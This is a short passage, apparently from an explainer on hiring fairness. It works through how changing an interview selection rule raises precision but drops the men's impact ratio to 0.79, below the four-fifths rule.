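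The employer would then interview the people in that band who have had a break, 44 men and 108 women, along with the 200 men and 200 women in the top band. Precision would rise from 35% to about 44%. But the selection rates would be 24.4% for men and 30.8% for women, so the impact ratio for men would be 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, which the original tool met.
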